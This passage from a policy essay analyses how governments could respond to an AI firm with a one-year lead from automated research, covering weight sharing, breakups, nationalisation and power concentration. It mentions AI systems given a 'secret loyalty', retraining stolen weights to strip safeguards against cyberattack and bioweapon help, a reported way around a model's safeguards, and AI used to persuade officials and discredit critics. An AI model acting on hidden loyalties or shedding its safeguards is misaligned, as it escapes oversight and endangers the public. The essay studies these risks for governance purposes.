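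Besanson and Celani's *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an earlier paper with the same main title, would impose such duties only where evidence shows that a firm is a gatekeeper. Firm A might escape them, since no outside business can depend on a system that Firm A has never sold.

### Copies that nobody can take back

A court can't recall model weights the way it can end a patent licence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a small cluster can run the finished model. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, and nobody has found a reliable way to prove that they have deleted every copy.

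Sharing weights could therefore spread dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. A company that received them could retrain the model to remove its limits on helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Every extra holder would also be another target for thieves. If a foreign intelligence service had a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one company, and the risks were independent, having six holders would raise the yearly chance of at least one theft to about 26%. Japanese copier makers needed years of their own work to benefit from Xerox's patents, but a foreign developer with stolen weights, chips and some skill could start using the model almost at once.

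A government could avoid part of this danger by ordering Firm A to give others access to its model without giving them copies. Approved users would send their work to a model on secure computers, where an operator would check who they were, refuse dangerous requests and keep records. Project Glasswing worked broadly like this, although Anthropic chose the partners. An independent operator could choose the users instead, which would reduce Firm A's power to favour its friends. An approved user could still misuse the answers.

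Supervised access has a different weakness if the aim is competition. A rival that may use the model for medicine or customer service, but not for AI research, will stay a year behind. If the rules do allow AI research, the rival's plans pass through the operator's computers, and the operator has to judge which experiments are safe. Supervised access is better suited to spreading the benefits of a lead than to ending it. Spreading the benefits could still be worthwhile. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, recommends keeping the best AI available to many parties, within and across countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

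### Three ways to split the company

The government could separate Firm A's computing from its research by making it sell its data centres. Firm A would then rent chips from the new owner, as its rivals could. Unless the government also rationed the chips, Firm A could probably outbid everyone else, because it would have the most valuable use for them. The main benefit would be that an outside company could see some of what Firm A was doing. The Cairo Review notes press reports that Amazon's cloud business alerted American officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which the government then temporarily restricted. The Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI.

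Separating research from products would remove the motive to give competitors bad service, because the research company would have no product of its own to favour. AT&T's local companies similarly lost their reason to favour Western Electric after the 1984 split. But the research company would keep its lead. Separation might also slow its research, since users' requests and corrections help to train the next model and sales help to pay for chips. It would not affect a system that Firm A uses only for its own research, because there would be no product business to split off.

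Splitting the laboratory into two competing companies would be the most drastic option. They would have to divide its buildings, but each could take a complete copy of the weights, the code and the research records, and so would start a year ahead of everyone else. IG Farben's successors likewise all started with its patents but had to divide its plants.

The two halves of Firm A would have to divide its people and chips. If each got half the chips, it could run half as many research agents and experiments as Firm A did. In Chan and colleagues' equation, which counts only research labour, each half would progress at about 38% of Firm A's old pace. On Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter about equally, each would progress at 50% of that pace. If the closest rival progressed at Firm A's old pace throughout, it would catch up after about 19 months in the first case and 24 in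 the second.

In this example the lead ends because the leaders slow down, which helps a foreign rival as much as a domestic one. A country that feared falling behind foreign rivals would therefore be reluctant to split the firm. But a split would give it two advanced suppliers to choose from, and competition might push both to find better methods. It would also leave two sets of model weights to guard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that antitrust remedies for AI laboratories could have unintended security consequences, including disruption to oversight.

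### What state control would bring

If the government took control of Firm A, officials could examine the best system, decide who used it and stop a training run. They could also decide later whether to license the system, but they would not gain the ability to improve it.

jhallard imagines a dispute in which the government begins by demanding a model without restrictions and ends up with seats on the developer's board. Staff work less hard, senior researchers leave, and investors become wary. Security clearances divide the people who remain. The government finally controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors. This is a thought experiment with invented details, so it can't show how likely the outcome is. But Schneier and Sanders, who support nationalising AI companies that fail in the market, agree that models lose much of their value within months. A government that seized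 a model and lost the people who could build the next one would soon have little to show for it.

Governments have lacked expertise before and left the work to companies. When the United States took over the telephone system in 1918, it kept AT&T's managers in place, and it later had contractors run most of its nuclear plants. That arrangement is less reassuring if officials can't judge the work. They can check test scores and compliance forms, but jhallard thinks they would struggle to see more important things, such as which team is likely to make the next advance.

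Automated research could make state control easier. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure, jhallard argues, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research looks more like an ordinary defence contractor. Firm A is partway to the second arrangement. A government that took its chips, weights and code would also get most of its research workforce, which can't resign. On this point, the old cases of state control may fit AI better as automation advances.

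The same change would remove a check on the government. Officials who need hundreds of researchers to cooperate have to persuade them, and some researchers may refuse or warn the public. With automated research, power could move from a firm to a few officials who need hardly anyone's consent. Chan and colleagues warn that if important state functions are automated, someone could need fewer people's cooperation to seize power. They add that badly designed controls could let a government slow research everywhere except at a favoured company.

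*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a government project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. Both staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff could raise safety objections anonymously through a representative. The board would also limit what automated researchers may do, with closer oversight as they speed up the work. These rules would make abuse harder, but they rely on the government continuing to obey them after it gains a very powerful system.

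### One central project or several

Some people would go further and merge the leading Western developers into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the main arguments for a merger. Western developers would no longer have to race one another, so they might take more care. Pooling their chips could lengthen the American lead over China and allow a pause at a dangerous moment. The project would also have fewer systems to protect and more government help protecting them.

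None of these benefits is certain. China might centralise its own research and try harder to steal American weights. A large project might be slow and bureaucratic. If politicians had justified it as a race against China, they might find it harder to pause. Regulation could also reduce racing between separate companies without merging them.

The strongest objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the skill and motive to expose its mistakes, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems. Someone inside could also more easily give its AI systems a secret loyalty. The paper tentatively concludes that centralising would do more harm than good for this reason, but stresses that the answer is very uncertain.

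Others prefer a project run by several countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies could be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by a single technology company or state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) also expresses a weak preference for a coalition of democracies, under temporary rules that the members would have to renegotiate. It warns that the first developer to build AGI might become so powerful that its chief executive effectively ruled the world.

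The earlier Forethought paper compares a single project with several, while the later one compares a government with a private company, so their views on government control need not conflict. If Firm A is already a year ahead, having several equal projects is not possible in the short run. Merging all the companies would then bring less benefit, because no Western rival is close enough to race Firm A. It would also remove the other companies' experts as independent critics, whereas a government that controlled only Firm A would leave them outside, still able to examine its claims. If the government intervenes at all, this is a reason to prefer controlling only Firm A to a full merger.

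*AGI and World Government* argues that a private company is less likely than a government project to dominate the world, because the company's own government can watch it and take it over by force. This argument holds only if the government notices the lead, acts in time, can manage without the firm's help, and can overcome any resistance.

### If the government cannot see the lead

IBM's lead in computers was widely known because its machines stood in customers' offices. Firm A's best system never leaves the company, so outsiders can't judge its lead as easily. Chan and colleagues report that existing disclosure rules either don't properly cover a developer's use of AI in its own research or don't specify which figures the developer must report.

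Large data centres are hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* estimates that the biggest training runs of 2030 could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. But the size of a data centre reveals little about the quality of the methods used inside. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A firm a year ahead in methods could therefore match its rival with between a third and a sixtieth of the computing power, and an official who counted chips might mistake it for the smaller project.

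The closest precedent for a hidden lead in automated research may be AT&T's answering machine, which the company developed in the 1930s and kept secret. It is a weak match because the machine threatened nobody and gave AT&T no new power over the state. The lack of a better example doesn't show that hidden leads are rare, since a firm that keeps its lead secret leaves few records of it.

Inspectors inside the company could solve much of this problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their methods are becoming more efficient. Without such rules, officials might have to rely on employees to warn them, and automated research leaves fewer employees who know enough to do so.

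### If there is no time to act

American antitrust cases have taken years, while AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the difficulty of responding in time with a version of the last century that runs ten times as fast. In that version, the United States drops an atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

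People would still need time to think, and legislatures would still meet on their usual schedules. Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022) lists the speed of development as one of six factors that affect whether competition law can still control AI developers. It concludes that the law would remain a strong tool in some scenarios and become much weaker in others.

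Some remedies have come too late, such as the 1956 order that made IBM share its know-how for punched-card machines. But governments have also acted within days, as when the US Navy stopped General Electric's sale to Marconi and China halted Ant's share offering. In both cases officials only had to block a transaction, and designing a licence or dividing a company takes far longer. A government could probably order Firm A to pause in time, if it had the legal power, but it would then have to work out the rest of its response during the pause.

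### If the government depends on the firm

Bell is the closest precedent for a government that depends on the leading firm. The Defense Department relied on Bell and helped to save it from a break-up in the 1950s. This delayed the remedy by almost three decades, but the department could not stop the break-up in 1984.

Firm A might have a stronger hold over its government. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. If the armed forces used Firm A's systems in this way, they would depend on the firm more for the next version than for the one they had. A dispute could leave them with a model that still worked but soon fell behind. A second supplier would reduce that dependence, which is one of the better security arguments for splitting the laboratory in two.

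The wider economy could come to depend on Firm A as well. Barnett expects restrictions to become more costly and less popular as businesses build AI into their work and investors pay for data centres expecting progress to continue. Officials could reduce that cost by letting people keep using existing models and restricting only the development of new ones.

### If the firm uses its technology to resist

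Bell and IBM resisted the government with lawyers and lobbyists. Firm A could also use AI to argue its case to millions of voters or to find the arguments most likely to persuade a particular official. Barnett describes an early sign of this, in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit its critics. *AGI and World Government* speculates about much greater powers, such as disarming other countries' forces without bloodshed. Nothing developers have released comes close to that, and a one-year lead would give Firm A such powers only if progress became extremely fast.

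The nearest historical case is probably the British East India Company. It governed much of India, commanded more than 200,000 soldiers by the 1850s, and had long counted members of Parliament among its shareholders. Parliament still took away most of the company's trading monopoly in India in 1813, and the Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, after a rebellion. The company's soldiers were of little use against Parliament, because the company was legally based in London and its directors were there.

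Firm A's managers and many of its data centres would also be within reach of the police and the courts, which is a strong reason to expect a government to win an open confrontation. The East India Company's history is less reassuring about quieter resistance, because the Company kept its power for generations partly by staying on good terms with politicians. A firm with exceptionally good advice on how to do that might never face a confrontation.

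Public opinion could also turn against the company. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" AI laboratories, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune linked the political mood to job losses in the technology industry. A company using AI to persuade the public would have to overcome such grievances, and its rivals and the government would have persuasive AI too, though perhaps not as good.

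### Whether leads will stay small

All this matters much less if no developer can stay a year ahead, and sceptics have good evidence that none can. A different developer has taken the top place among released models every few weeks, and open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Researchers also change employers, and California law lets them join a competitor immediately. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power.

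Competitors can also use a model's answers to train their own models. Developers' terms of use often forbid this, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) questions how much protection those terms give. Trade secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it. It is unclear whether training on a competing model's answers counts, and American courts disagree about whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering at all.

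But hiring people does not always transfer a lead. Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind tens of millions of dollars in pay, but jhallard wrote in early 2026 that Meta had still not rejoined the leading American developers. jhallard also thinks a small advantage can grow, because better models attract more users, whose data and money help build the next model.

More importantly, methods might not keep spreading once AI did the research. So far they have spread largely through people and products. Firm A's research agents wouldn't move to a competitor, and outsiders couldn't train on the answers of a system that Firm A never sold. Theft would remain possible, and rivals could automate their own research and rediscover the same methods, especially if they knew that someone had already succeeded.

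Public rankings can't settle how long leads last, because they leave out unreleased systems. An independent body would have to run the same tests on several developers' best internal systems every few months. If rivals with similar computing power repeatedly needed more than a year to match the leader, and the delay grew with each generation, the sceptics would be wrong. The evidence would be stronger if the delay persisted after senior researchers moved to those rivals. If the internal gap stayed at a few months, the sceptics would be right about how long leads last, though a few months could still matter a great deal if progress sped up. METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic suggest that developers may allow this kind of access, but measuring a lead would require it at several competing companies at once.
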